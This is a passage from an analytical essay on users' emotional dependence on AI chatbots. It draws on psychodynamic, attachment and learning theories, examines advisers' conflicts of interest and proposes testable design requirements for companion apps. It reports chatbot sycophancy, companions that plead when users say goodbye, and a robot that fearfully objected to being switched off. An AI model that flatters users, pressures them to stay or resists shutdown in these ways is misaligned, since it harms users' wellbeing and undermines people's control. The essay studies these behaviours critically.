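The definitions borrow from several branches of psychology, often without naming them. The most obvious example is the word "attachment". The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why children seek out a particular caregiver when they are frightened and protest when that person leaves. OpenAI's guide checks for "exclusive attachment" to the model, and the European Commission's 2020 checklist includes a question about "disproportionate attachment". Neither document explains how it uses the theory, in which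 attachment is normal and often healthy. Nguyen and colleagues analysed conversations from a survey that asked users directly about their attachment to chatbots.

Most of the warning signs come from models of addiction. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that found conflict, withdrawal, tolerance and relapse in people's use of chatbots, along with disrupted sleep and schoolwork. Their own definition includes "compulsive" use, and China's rules mention addiction. OpenAI's concern about harm to a user's obligations also resembles the "conflict" in these models. The comparison has limits, because longer use isn't always a sign of tolerance, which means needing more of something to get the same effect. A man who talks to a chatbot for longer each night after his wife's death may just have more to say.

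The term "overreliance" comes from research on people who accept a computer's wrong answers. Some researchers now separate practical dependence from emotional dependence. LLM-D12, a questionnaire that Nguyen and colleagues mention, has separate measures for depending on a chatbot for tasks and depending on it for a relationship. A lawyer who can't draft a letter without ChatGPT could score high on task dependence and low on relationship dependence.

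Crisis care has shaped what chatbots do once they detect a problem. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, de-escalate and direct people to professional help. Anthropic's banner with helpline numbers follows the same pattern, as do the suicide protocols in American state laws. This approach is sound for someone at immediate risk of self-harm, but it does little for someone who grows isolated over months without ever being in a crisis.

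The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) warns that chatbots may feed reassurance-seeking in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, a mechanism familiar from cognitive behavioural therapy. Someone who repeatedly asks whether a headache could be a tumour feels better after each answer, and so becomes more likely to ask again. A chatbot is unusually good at keeping this going because it doesn't lose patience as a friend would.

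### No named psychodynamic expertise

In these accounts of their advisers, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names anyone with psychodynamic expertise. OpenAI's biographies of its council members mention neuroscience, computing, public health and digital therapy, but not psychoanalysis or psychodynamic therapy. For the physician network, OpenAI gives the members' professions and the number of countries represented, but not how the members trained. Anthropic gives no details of its in-house experts' backgrounds.

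Some of the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists from 60 countries have very probably trained in psychodynamic therapy, and they may have drawn on that training when they rated replies. But the published record does not show that they did, or that any company asked them to.

The APA's advisory uses one idea rooted in psychoanalysis, although therapists of most schools now use it. The advisory warns that chatbots can create a false sense of "therapeutic alliance", the trusting bond between patient and therapist that helps to predict whether treatment works. It lists the jobs of its 15 panel members but not their theoretical leanings.

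### What professional bodies ask for

The APA issued its first advisory on AI and adolescents in June 2025. According to Kaminske's *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, it treats AI as neither all good nor all bad. That September, the association's chief of psychology, Mitch Prinstein, testified to a Senate subcommittee about chatbots and young people, in a statement titled *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. The APA's November advisory covered users of all ages and addressed dependence directly.

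The American Psychological Association asks developers to keep reminding users that they are talking to an AI, encourage breaks, limit the chatbot's memory and reduce its human-like features. It wants psychologists involved "throughout the entire development process". It also asks researchers to find out which moments in a conversation are most likely to produce dependence, and asks companies to give independent researchers access to their data.

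Some of this advice goes further than the evidence supports. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives stronger support for reducing human-like features than for limiting memory, which had little effect on attachment.

The advisory demands independent audits before release for models "intended for wellness or mental health support". This seems to leave out general assistants such as ChatGPT, even though the APA stresses that people use them for support regardless of their purpose. A separate recommendation would require independent testing of any AI system that children can use. That testing would help an adult who comes to depend on a general assistant only if the testers happened to look for problems that also affect adults.

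The APA names ChatGPT and Character.AI as examples of products with "little to no evidence-base, expert input, or post-market monitoring". This was too harsh about expert input to ChatGPT, since OpenAI had announced its work with more than 170 clinicians the month before. The APA's point about evidence was stronger, because clinicians' approval of a reply does not show that the reply helps anyone.

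Psychologists have an interest in the matter, since the American Psychological Association (APA) is recommending that companies hire or consult its members. In the APA's April 2026 survey of psychologists who treat patients, only 24% thought that patients would one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals. They may be right, but people in most professions expect the public to prefer them to a machine. Only 6.3% of the practitioners invited completed the survey, according to epocrates.

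In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman says he wants human experts to oversee how developers evaluate AI used in mental health care. He fears that AI systems will otherwise evaluate themselves by AI standards instead of clinical ones. OpenAI's automated tests come fairly close to this because one model grades another, although clinicians reviewed the grading guide.

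### The complaint that clinicians came late

The psychiatrist Allen Frances, a former head of psychiatry at Duke University, has been among the sharpest critics. In Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), he welcomed OpenAI's promises to improve but doubted the company's sincerity. Two months later, in *How Can Chatbots Be Made Safe for Psychiatric Patients* (2025), he interviewed Justin Angel, a software engineer who works on AI and psychotherapy. Angel argued that older therapy chatbots such as Woebot became effective only after mental health professionals had set their direction and checked their methods. He said newer chatbots are far more fluent but lack that clinical oversight.

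The dates largely support the complaint. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. In August 2024 it warned that GPT-4o might encourage emotional dependence. A year later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that the company was working with more than 90 physicians but still assembling its advisory council. OpenAI published that post on the day Adam Raine's parents sued it over their son's death. It did not add emotional dependence to its standard tests for new models until October 2025.

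OpenAI had already worked with the MIT Media Lab on the month-long trial, which is more than most companies have done. But it was slow to introduce related tests before release and to give clinicians a standing role.

Woebot is also an easier case than ChatGPT because it had a single purpose, so clinicians could write its replies in advance. No psychologist could have scripted ChatGPT, which may be helping with a tax return when the user mentions a divorce. ChatGPT's range of uses is a good reason to involve clinicians differently, but it doesn't justify involving them so late.

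### Payment and independence

OpenAI's announcements do not say whether it pays the council or the physicians, or whether its work with the APA involves payment. Readers cannot judge how independent an adviser is without knowing the terms. Paying clinicians for their time is not improper, and unpaid advice would come mainly from people who can afford to give it.

Woebot's maker was more open about this. Its founder, Alison Darcy, says in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication that a paid physician from outside the company chaired the three-member committee that reviewed safety problems. She also says that such thorough safety work was so slow and expensive that other companies might be tempted to avoid regulation altogether.

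Several of OpenAI's advisers have other interests or ties to the company. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a council member, co-founded a business that makes digital games for mental health. Robert Ross had earlier advised a commission on OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Munmun De Choudhury has disclosed that she both sits on the council and studies overreliance with Nguyen and colleagues. Sara Johansen, one of the council's eight original members, now heads OpenAI's product policy on mental health and well-being. She probably has more influence there than she had as an adviser, but she no longer advises the company from outside.

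The APA faces a similar difficulty. Its November 2025 advisory called for independent researchers to be free from conflicts of interest, and nine months later the association was working with OpenAI. At least four of the advisory's 15 panel members listed posts at private firms, including two AI businesses. This doesn't show that the APA has softened its views, and it can probably achieve more by talking to OpenAI than by refusing to. But it would be better placed to criticise the company if the two published the terms of their work.

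OpenAI also pays for research on its own products' effects. Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for research the company described as independent. Its charitable foundation supports a Child Mind Institute project to measure young people's mental health while they use chatbots. In September 2026 the company invited applications for another $5 million to study how AI affects teenagers.

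SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a critical blog post, examines the terms of the September call for grant proposals. A panel of OpenAI's own researchers and experts reviews the proposals, alongside advisers. OpenAI addresses doubts about independence through its criteria, which favour projects that can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not these suit AI companies. It strongly encourages grantees to publish but does not require them to do so or ask them to register their methods in advance.

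Company-funded research can produce findings that are inconvenient for the company. OpenAI and MIT ran a trial and reported that heavy users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent. The greater risk is that researchers with company funding never get to ask certain questions. A company might readily pay for a comparison of two break reminders, but be slower to pay for a study of whether fifteen-year-olds would be better off without the product.

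## Psychodynamic ideas applied to chatbots

Psychodynamic therapists look for patterns from a patient's past relationships in their present ones. If a patient is furious that a session started two minutes late, the therapist wonders whether someone else used to keep the patient waiting. Some therapists now ask similar questions about how people relate to chatbots. Their answers rest mostly on theory and imagined cases, although researchers have recently begun to measure some of what the theory describes.

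Marta is an invented user, a translator who works alone at home. Her father used to search her schoolwork for mistakes. Every evening she asks a chatbot whether a client's short email means he is annoyed with her. She apologises for asking again, and the chatbot's answer calms her for about an hour. She used to ask a friend, but has stopped phoning her.

### Transference and projection

In Sigmund Freud's account of transference, patients redirect onto the therapist feelings they first had toward someone else. *Like I'm Talking to a Real Person* (Holohan and Fiske, 2021) gives the example of a patient whose therapist has a haircut like her father's. She starts protesting as she did with her father, finds the therapist hard to trust and misses sessions. If the therapist notices, they can discuss it, and such discussions are a significant part of most psychodynamic therapies.

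Holohan and Fiske then imagine a patient who talks freely to a therapy chatbot because a robot can't judge her. Her mother judged her constantly, and she still sees her mother as an authority. She therefore sees no authority in a chatbot that never judges, and comes to treat it with disdain even though it makes her feel safe. They acknowledge that this is speculation. In 2021 they knew of no studies of transference in AI therapy, only suggestive remarks, such as one user's delight that the therapy chatbot Woebot had "remembered" to check in, when its check-ins were scheduled.

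Projection usually means attributing to someone else a feeling one doesn't want to recognise in oneself. If Marta is angry with her client but complains that the chatbot sounds irritated, she may be projecting. Expecting the chatbot to find fault because her father did would be transference.

Marta's chats would show evidence of transference if she reacted in a way the chatbot's words don't explain, such as reading "two small corrections" as contempt. The attitude she sees in the chatbot should also resemble how she describes her father, and users with different parents should react differently. Affection alone is weak evidence, since a kind reply is a good reason to feel friendly.

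*Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (2025), a review, proposes the term in its title for a process in which a vulnerable user unconsciously projects needs and expectations onto a generative AI chatbot. The chatbot adapts to the user's language and seems to confirm them. The review calls this cycle "emotional looping" and suggests that it can lead to a "synthetic attachment". It uses "projection" rather than "transference" because, in its account, transference occurs between conscious beings who can recognise each other.

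*Artificial Analysis?* (Chapman, 2025) takes the opposite view, following the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. For Lacan, patients direct transference at a "subject-supposed-to-know", someone they assume knows the truth about them. Chapman argues that a book, a film or a website can fill that position, so transference to an AI is almost trivially possible.

Chapman has the better argument about the definition. Transference concerns what the patient brings, and people can still argue with a parent who died years ago. The review's "projection" also covers relationship patterns that users carry over from the past, which is very close to transference. The loop it describes is a more useful contribution. Researchers could test it by checking whether Marta's fears and the chatbot's replies become more alike over several weeks. The review supports the idea with anecdotes and related studies.

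A second mind matters more after transference begins. The review points out that a chatbot cannot take in a user's feelings and respond to them ethically. Chapman raises a similar problem with psychosis, in which a patient may come to experience the analyst as a persecutor. A human analyst who notices this can calm the situation, but Chapman questions whether an AI could. *Transference and the psychological interplay in AI-enhanced mental healthcare* (Joseph and Babu, 2024) adds that people with personality disorders might read an AI's replies as personal rejections, and that companies might exploit transference to increase use.

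### The therapist's own reactions

Countertransference is the therapist's emotional response to the patient. Early analysts mostly considered it a nuisance, but since about 1950 many have used it as information about the patient. For example, a patient who can't admit to being angry may irritate the therapist, who can then treat that irritation as a clue to the patient's anger.

Govrin (2025), in *Beyond the black box*, argues that a chatbot lacks the clues a therapist gets from his own emotional reactions to a patient. He treated Rebecca, a 29-year-old graphic designer, after her fourth failed relationship. She copied his appearance and way of speaking, and bombarded him with gifts and emails. He became withdrawn and mentally foggy in sessions, and supervision helped him realise that he was protecting himself from being consumed. The breakthrough came when he told her that they were both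 struggling to remain two separate people.

Govrin then imagines Rebecca with an AI therapist. It would thank her for her compliments, treat her copying as engagement and never need a rest from her. He acknowledges that this half of the comparison is hypothetical, that an AI might help her in ways he can't foresee, and that being a practising therapist may bias him.

It is debatable whether a therapist needs the fatigue itself or only the information it provides. Software could detect that Rebecca writes 40 times a day and has adopted the chatbot's phrases. Therapists also misread their own feelings, which is one reason they have supervision. But a feeling can alert a therapist to something nobody had thought to count. This advantage is smaller with a well-known problem, such as Marta's requests for reassurance, than with an unfamiliar one. Her chats would show whether the chatbot answers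 her fortieth question about an annoyed client differently from her first, as a friend probably would.

Govrin also argues from logic. The psychoanalyst Ignacio Matte-Blanco proposed that the unconscious treats every relation *R* as if it worked in both directions:

*R*(*x*, *y*) → *R*(*y*, *x*)

The unconscious treats relationships as reversible, so if John is Peter's father, Peter is also John's father. It also treats "before" and "after" as interchangeable, which would explain why it ignores time. Govrin concludes that algorithms cannot replicate the unconscious because they follow classical logic, which distinguishes a relationship from its reverse.

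This argument is weak. A program built on classical logic can store both statements, and a language model can write a dream in which a son is his father's father. Govrin himself notes that critics have questioned Matte-Blanco's logic and the evidence for it. Even if the argument were right, therapists don't have to replicate a patient's unconscious to treat the patient, and the argument would do little to explain why Marta depends on a chatbot.

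### Mirroring and optimal frustration

The psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut thought children develop a stable sense of their own worth when their parents respond to them with pleasure, which he called mirroring. All parents sometimes fail to do this, but if the disappointments are small enough to bear, children gradually learn to reassure themselves. Kohut called these bearable disappointments "optimal frustration".

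Danielle Knafo applies both ideas in *Dear Dr Danielle*, an advice column from the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsA). She argues that chatbots offer "mirroring without limit" because companies train them to please and validate. She thinks people need the pushback a real friend gives in order to grow. Niculescu (2026), in *When the market asks no price*, similarly criticises chatbots for offering "narcissistic reflection" in place of engagement that could change a person. Schimmenti and Costanzo (2026), in *Between echo and presence*, warn that chatbots may reinforce emotions that users have not worked through.

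If these critics are right, a chatbot's replies should follow the user's mood and rarely correct it, and the user should become less able to bear correction. The first prediction has some support. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that the emotions in companion chatbots' replies matched those in users' messages far more often than expected by chance. It concludes that chatbots also amplify users' emotions. But the slopes relating the strength of emotion in replies to its strength in users' messages ranged from 0.089 to 0.333. If both were measured on the same scale, the chatbot's emotion rose by at most a third as much as the user's, which is partial matching rather than amplification.

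Knafo goes too far in saying that chatbots never meaningfully challenge people. In Anthropic's study of people seeking personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in only a minority of conversations, even those about relationships. Sycophancy is still a problem in those cases, but Claude does not mirror people without limit.

There is less evidence that flattery makes people unable to bear frustration. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives. This fits Kohut's theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people compare their friends with the best listener they know. A trial would support Kohut's theory better if small disappointments helped people more than constant agreement or constant challenge did. If Kohut is right, Marta should gradually get better at reassuring herself when the chatbot sometimes admits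 that it can't tell what her client thinks.

### Holding and the therapeutic frame

Donald Winnicott, an English paediatrician and psychoanalyst, used the term "holding" for the reliable, attentive care that lets a baby develop a sense of self. A therapist offers something similar by staying calm and present while the patient is distressed. Govrin thinks this requires a body, because patients respond to breathing, posture and gaze. But Chapman notes that online analysis had already removed the analyst's physical presence.

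A stronger argument is that holding depends on commitment. Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025), in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, point out that human attention is limited, so giving it to someone means giving up other uses of it. They cite research in which people facing emotional difficulties were willing to wait much longer for a human reply even though an AI could reply immediately. If the argument is right, the same words should comfort people less when they think a machine wrote them. Studies reviewed in the paper found that people rate replies lower when they believe an AI wrote them.

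The therapeutic frame is the set of limits around therapy, such as fixed times, fees and a definite end to each session. Patients may resent waiting for the next session, and the therapist can help them understand and tolerate that resentment. A chatbot is available at any hour. Holohan and Fiske observe that even the word "session" depends on there being an end. If these limits matter, Marta should find waiting harder over the months and start writing to the chatbot sooner after each worry.

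The short weekday conversations in the trial by Kirk and colleagues somewhat resembled a therapeutic frame, but participants' sadness at parting still grew. A timetable is therefore not enough to prevent attachment, although the trial had no comparison group with unlimited access. A therapist would add that the limits help only if someone talks with the patient about the frustration they cause.

### The transitional object

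Winnicott called a small child's special blanket or teddy bear a transitional object. It helps the child manage the parent's absence, and the child both finds it in the world and creates its meaning. Sensible parents don't ask whether the bear is alive. Hewitt's *Extended Minds, Ethical Agents, and Techno-Subjectivity in the Worlds of AI* describes tools in general as both found and created in this way.

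Winnicott's idea of the transitional object, such as a child's comfort blanket, fits the fact that people can know they are talking to software and still be comforted. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that users felt the full emotional weight of a humanlike relationship without accepting that their AI companion was conscious. Winnicott also said that the object must never change unless the child changes it, so on this view, a company that alters a familiar chatbot is like a parent who washes the blanket.

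Winnicott expected the transitional object to lose its importance without any mourning as the child's world widened. If a chatbot works in the same way, people should use it less as their other relationships improve, and should hardly notice the change. *Digital Companionship* offers some encouragement, describing most chatbot relationships as temporary supplements to human ones and finding that the confidence users gained often carried over to their interactions with other people. But about a third of users also reported negative consequences, including shame.

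Govrin expects the opposite for someone like Rebecca, for whom an AI would be a "transitional object that refused to transition". Since the concept can describe both outcomes, its supporters would need to say in advance which users will outgrow their chatbots.

### Epistemic trust

Mentalization is the ability to understand one's own and other people's actions in terms of thoughts and feelings. Epistemic trust is openness to learning from someone who seems genuine and reliable. Yirmiya and Fonagy argue that therapy works mainly by fostering this trust. Patients who feel accurately understood become willing to learn from the therapist, and then from other people.

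They doubt that a chatbot can fully achieve this, because it has no goodwill and cannot understand or be understood as a person can. A therapist who misunderstands a patient and then corrects the mistake can strengthen the patient's trust. They regard a chatbot's misunderstanding as a mechanical error, so correcting it would not have the same meaning. They also worry about people who have experienced trauma, who may combine deep mistrust with credulity. But they accept that feeling understood may have some value even when the understanding is simulated, and that imagining a chatbot's mind might exercise a person's "mentalizing muscles".

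If the chatbot helps Marta mentalize, she should start to suggest other explanations for the client's email, such as that he was in a hurry, and perhaps phone her friend to ask. If it does harm, she will accept its verdict as she would a calculator's and stop wondering what the client thinks.

The evidence so far gives the theory only mixed support. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared five days of friendly AI conversation with keeping a journal. Participants rated the technology's empathy at 67.8 after the conversations and 51.6 after journaling, but their trust in chatbots was almost the same (3.30 and 3.25). However, trust in chatbots in general is different from willingness to learn from a particular one, and five days is a short time.

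In the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it at the end. Those who felt that it shared their emotions were also more dependent, though to a lesser extent. The researchers measured trust and dependence at the same time, so it is unclear which came first.

Kirk and colleagues found that participants' sense of being understood by the AI fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, while their sadness at parting rose by 1.9. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that feeling understood sustains the bond. Yirmiya and Fonagy could reply that a person can cling to a source of comfort without learning anything from it.

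### What studies of attachment style have found

Researchers have mostly measured attachment style, which is easier to measure than transference. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) explains the two dimensions of attachment style. People high in attachment anxiety fear rejection and seek intense closeness, while people high in avoidance are uncomfortable with intimacy and keep their distance. According to Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*, Yang and Oshio developed a questionnaire that applies these dimensions to AI, using two pilot studies and a formal study of 265 people.

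*Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaires from 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 with 19,930 messages from 105 chat histories. People with more anxious attachment engaged with ChatGPT more emotionally (*r* = 0.40) and trusted its information more. They also used more emotional words and more words such as "I" and "me".

But they did not send more messages, so a company that looked only at the amount of use would miss the difference. Most of the messages sampled from highly anxious users were about homework, technical help or information. A few were much more personal, such as "Can you please love me?"

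Wang and colleagues say that anxiously attached users were more dependent on ChatGPT, but their only question about dependence asked whether people worried about relying on it for tasks. Attachment anxiety did not significantly predict the answers. The study also measured people's feelings about romantic partners, so it can't show that anyone transferred feelings from a parent to ChatGPT.

Other results are less consistent. Yirmiya and Fonagy cite a study in which anxiously attached people trusted AI less, but trusted it more after researchers prompted them to feel secure. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* found that people tended to depend more on AI companions that met more of their psychological needs, and the link was slightly stronger among anxiously attached people. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported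 findings* cautions that such studies don't show whether insecurity precedes or follows heavy use.

The experiment that comes closest to testing transference is by Hwang and colleagues, who found that people came to see a plain new chatbot much as they saw their own AI companions. The participants evidently brought expectations with them, but these came from another chatbot, and ordinary learning could explain that without reference to childhood.

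### Three explanations for one user

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found studies that draw on theories as different as behavioural addiction and the psychology of love. The choice of theory affects how one would explain Marta's behaviour.

A psychodynamic therapist would begin with Marta's father. She expects criticism, apologises in advance and asks the chatbot for the approval he withheld. The chatbot gives it every night, so she never finds out why she needs it. An attachment researcher would say she is anxious about rejection in general and seeks reassurance from whoever is available. Her father may have contributed to this, but other anxious people would show much the same pattern.

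Learning theory explains her questions as the kind of reassurance-seeking that the American Psychological Association warns about, without referring to her father or her fear of rejection. In this account, the relief that follows each answer keeps her asking, a process psychologists call negative reinforcement. Eventually the time of day may be enough to prompt her, even if the answers help less than they once did.

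The table gives the simplest version of each account's predictions.

| | Psychodynamic | Attachment | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes her write most | People who resemble her father | Any hint of rejection or absence | The usual worry, time and place |
| If the app gives her a new chatbot | She soon expects criticism from it too | She misses the old one and seeks reassurance from the new one | The habit fades unless the new one calms her as well |
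| If replies become less comforting | She feels the old hurt and may try harder to please | She asks more urgently | She may write more at first, then less |
| What would help | Recognising and working through the pattern | Dependable support from people | Finding relief in another way |

The results from Kirk and colleagues fit the learning account best. A relationship-seeking chatbot increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with a cold one, even as its appeal faded. The chatbot's manner was enough to produce this effect, so explaining it doesn't require reference to participants' parents. But an average effect doesn't explain why only some people become dependent, and attachment style or personal history may matter more to that difference.

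The three accounts can all be true. Marta's father may have taught her to fear criticism, the fear may have made her anxious about rejection, and the nightly relief may keep the habit going. Bowlby, who developed attachment theory, was himself a psychoanalyst.

### Testing the psychodynamic account

Critics since the philosopher Karl Popper have complained that psychoanalysis can explain any outcome, and so cannot predict which one will occur. For example, an analyst could say that a user who is polite to a chatbot is seeking her father's approval, that she is rebelling against him if she is rude, and that she is defending herself against her feelings about him if she is neither.

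Defenders can answer by making a prediction in advance. The American psychologist Lester Luborsky developed a method in which raters read people's stories about their relationships and record what the person wanted, how others responded and how the person reacted. One group of raters could apply it to Marta's stories about her family and another to her chats, with neither group seeing the other's material. If transference is occurring, her chats should match her own stories more closely than they match a stranger's.

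An experiment could provide stronger evidence. Another American psychologist, Susan Andersen, asked people to describe someone important to them and later showed them a description of a stranger who shared some of that person's traits. They tended to "remember" other traits of the important person that were not in the description. Researchers could adapt this by giving Marta two equally helpful chatbots, one with a few of her father's mannerisms and one with those of another participant's father. If she expected more criticism from the first, her past would be affecting how she saw the chatbot. This would still not prove that an unconscious conflict was responsible, because she could have learned that such mannerisms come before criticism.

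Some of the other concepts are also measurable. Researchers can count how often a chatbot matches a user's mood, and a questionnaire for epistemic trust already exists. Holding is harder to measure because it is partly a quality of someone's presence. A study could show that a chatbot misses what therapists notice through countertransference, but not that it does so because it lacks feelings.

Psychodynamic therapists sometimes point out that their treatment works, but this is weak support for their account of chatbots, because a treatment can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. Lemons cured eighteenth-century sailors of scurvy even though doctors often wrongly credited the fruit's acidity. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* notes that psychotherapies generally don't differ in effectiveness, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from features they share, such as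 a good relationship with the therapist.

A Norwegian trial tested transference more directly by randomly assigning 100 patients to a year of psychodynamic therapy in which the therapist either did or did not interpret the patient-therapist relationship. On average the two groups did equally well, but patients with a history of poor relationships benefited more from the interpretations. This supports discussing transference with some patients, but it doesn't show that chatbot users experience transference or that a chatbot could interpret it safely.

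Defenders can fairly reply that the same objection applies to their rivals, since the success of cognitive behavioural therapy doesn't prove its theory of chatbots either. Hewitt adds that psychoanalysis can explain why sensible warnings about AI relationships have so little effect, since they address what people know and not what they feel. Learning theory can explain this too, because knowing that a habit is bad rarely stops it. But learning theory would not lead anyone to ask Marta whom the chatbot reminds her of, and her answer might explain why one short email can upset her for a whole evening.

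Yirmiya and Fonagy warn their own profession against uncritically applying traditional frameworks to a fundamentally different relationship. They think clinicians who do so risk falling for the same illusion as their patients.

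## Turning clinical knowledge into design requirements

A therapist can adjust her approach when she senses that a patient is relying on her too heavily, but "don't let people rely too heavily" is too vague for an engineer to build or a tester to check. A usable design requirement has five parts: a clinical idea, an observable sign of the problem, a required behaviour, a test that the chatbot can fail, and a condition for changing or withdrawing the requirement.

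Simulated neediness is fairly easy to turn into a design requirement. The clinical idea is that a partner who fears abandonment often demands reassurance and resents the other person's friends. In a chatbot, the sign is a plea or complaint when the user says goodbye, and the required behaviour is a friendly farewell. A tester can have simulated users say goodbye in hundreds of realistic ways and count the pleas. If 299 farewells produce none, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because a chatbot that pleaded 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). After only ten farewells without a plea, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

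The requirement includes a condition for change because a clinical idea can be wrong, or right about patients but wrong about chatbot users. If a trial found that plain farewells made people feel dismissed, the company should rewrite its rule on farewells.

The table applies the same steps to six problems. "Published" means researchers have proposed the required behaviour. The tests, figures and conditions for change are illustrations in every row, as is everything else in the two rows marked "Illustration".

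| Clinical idea | Observable sign | Required behaviour | The chatbot fails if | Change or withdraw if | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity: one relationship crowds out the others | The user writes in three separate weeks that only the chatbot understands them | Encourage other sources of support | It agrees that the user needs nobody else in any of 300 simulated chats | Users see friends no more often, or start hiding such remarks | Published |
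| Repeated reassurance-seeking: brief relief keeps the worry going | The same question on 10 nights out of 14 | Ask for the user's own view before answering | It skips this step in more than 5% of simulated cases | Distress rises, or users take the question to another app | Illustration |
| Endings: people grieve when a bond stops without warning | The company schedules a closure or a major change of personality | Give notice and help users move or save their history | Any active user gets less than 90 days' notice | A long notice period prolongs distress | Published |
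| Simulated neediness: fear of abandonment makes a partner controlling | A plea or complaint at goodbye | Say a friendly goodbye | It pleads in any of 299 farewells | Users feel dismissed | Published |
| Constant validation: people need some disagreement to test their judgement | The chatbot takes the user's side after hearing only one account | Disagree gently where appropriate | It endorses more than 5% of plans that clinicians consider unwise | It starts contradicting users who are right | Published |
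| Memory of disclosures: a careless question can reopen a loss | The user has mentioned a death | Remember it, and let the user delete the memory | It asks after the dead person as if they were alive in any of 100 later chats | Users find the remembering intrusive | Illustration |

### Secure companions and planned endings

Most of the published rules in the table come from *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), which analyses four potentially harmful traits in detail and fourteen more briefly. For each of the four, the paper traces possible causes, such as training data with many depictions of jealous lovers, and possible harms, such as weaker friendships. It draws the traits from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and presents each causal link as a hypothesis to test.

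Their definition of harm is useful to a tester. A companion harms people if they end up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed version. By this standard, a companion that cheers up a lonely man can still harm him if one that acted less jealous would have cheered him up without causing him to lose his friends.

Knox and colleagues want AI companions to behave like securely attached partners. When the user goes out, the companion might reply, "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." In another sample reply, the companion claims that the user's other relationships make it feel calm. That claim fits poorly with their advice that companions should be open about being computer systems.

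They also want companions to avoid expressing fear or suffering unless this has a clear benefit, as it might in a virtual pet that people are meant to look after. In an experiment they cite, people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it had fearfully objected to being turned off.

Endings are harder to design. Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, died if their owners neglected them, which upset children. Some that were well cared for grew up, found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could similarly grow more independent, come to prefer time alone or reach the end of its story.

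A companion that announces it wants more time alone might spare users the guilt of leaving. But it would be simulating a desire, and someone whose husband has left may feel rejected again. Letting the user choose the ending would probably be safer. For example, the companion could offer a farewell to someone whose visits have dwindled over several months.

Knox and colleagues recommend that a company publish a plan at launch for any ending it causes. The plan might include insurance to keep the servers running, or a binding promise to release the code or hand the service to another organisation.

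### Learning from Replika users' complaints

In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) start from users' complaints. They collected 14,081 Reddit posts and comments about Replika, written between 2017 and the start of 2021, before fluent chatbots were common. They sorted these by keyword into four kinds of fault and a fifth category for intimate language, such as "best friend".

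Lost progress was the rarest fault, with 866 records. A reset, for example, could erase what a companion had learned over months. Vidler and Middleweek judge this fault the most emotionally distressing. Other users complained that their companion kept asking about relatives who had died.

Half of the records used intimate language, which the researchers take as evidence of real attachment. However, only 976 records both used intimate language and mentioned a fault. If every record fell into at least one of these categories, about 8,000 mentioned a fault, and only one in eight of those also used intimate language. The keywords are also loose, since "I love" could begin a sentence about a new feature.

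Their framework has developers assess each fault against rules about issues such as loneliness and psychological harm, then rank it by the human need it threatens. A reset that erases shared history threatens a user's sense of belonging, so developers would fix it before a fault that limits customisation. If two rules conflict, developers must record the trade-off they made.

Vidler and Middleweek also want the app to ask for consent repeatedly, not just at sign-up, and to explain what it stores. Companies should protect users' shared history so that it can be recovered, consult users before important changes, and support them through the transition.

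### Responses that match the pattern

Nguyen and colleagues propose that a chatbot adapt its responses to what a user repeatedly does. One woman in their study told a chatbot she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and it went badly. If a user often defers to the chatbot in this way, it could ask what they think before giving advice, or set out several possibilities. If a user writes as though nobody else matters, it could encourage them to consider other support. If the relationship with the chatbot keeps upsetting them, it could remind them that its memory and personality may change.

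Nguyen and colleagues want more intrusive responses to require stronger evidence, because a false alarm then does more harm. They say automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes response, such as contacting a third party.

Babu, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional AI and the Rise of Pseudo-Intimacy*, sort users into three levels of risk:

- Low-risk users have strong support offline and mostly use the app in the daytime.
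- Medium-risk users have moderate social anxiety or limited support, and use the app for long periods in the evening or rely on it more and more. The app should nudge them towards other people.
- High-risk users have severe social anxiety, little support and prolonged use at night. They may need session limits or a handover to a human.

An app can record the time of day, but it has to ask or guess about someone's anxiety and friendships. If it relied only on the time, it would flag nurses on night shifts and parents up with a baby. The strictest limits would also fall on people with the fewest alternatives. Cutting off a housebound man at midnight takes away his company without replacing it. A session limit therefore makes sense only if the handover to a human actually happens.

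### Certification in stages

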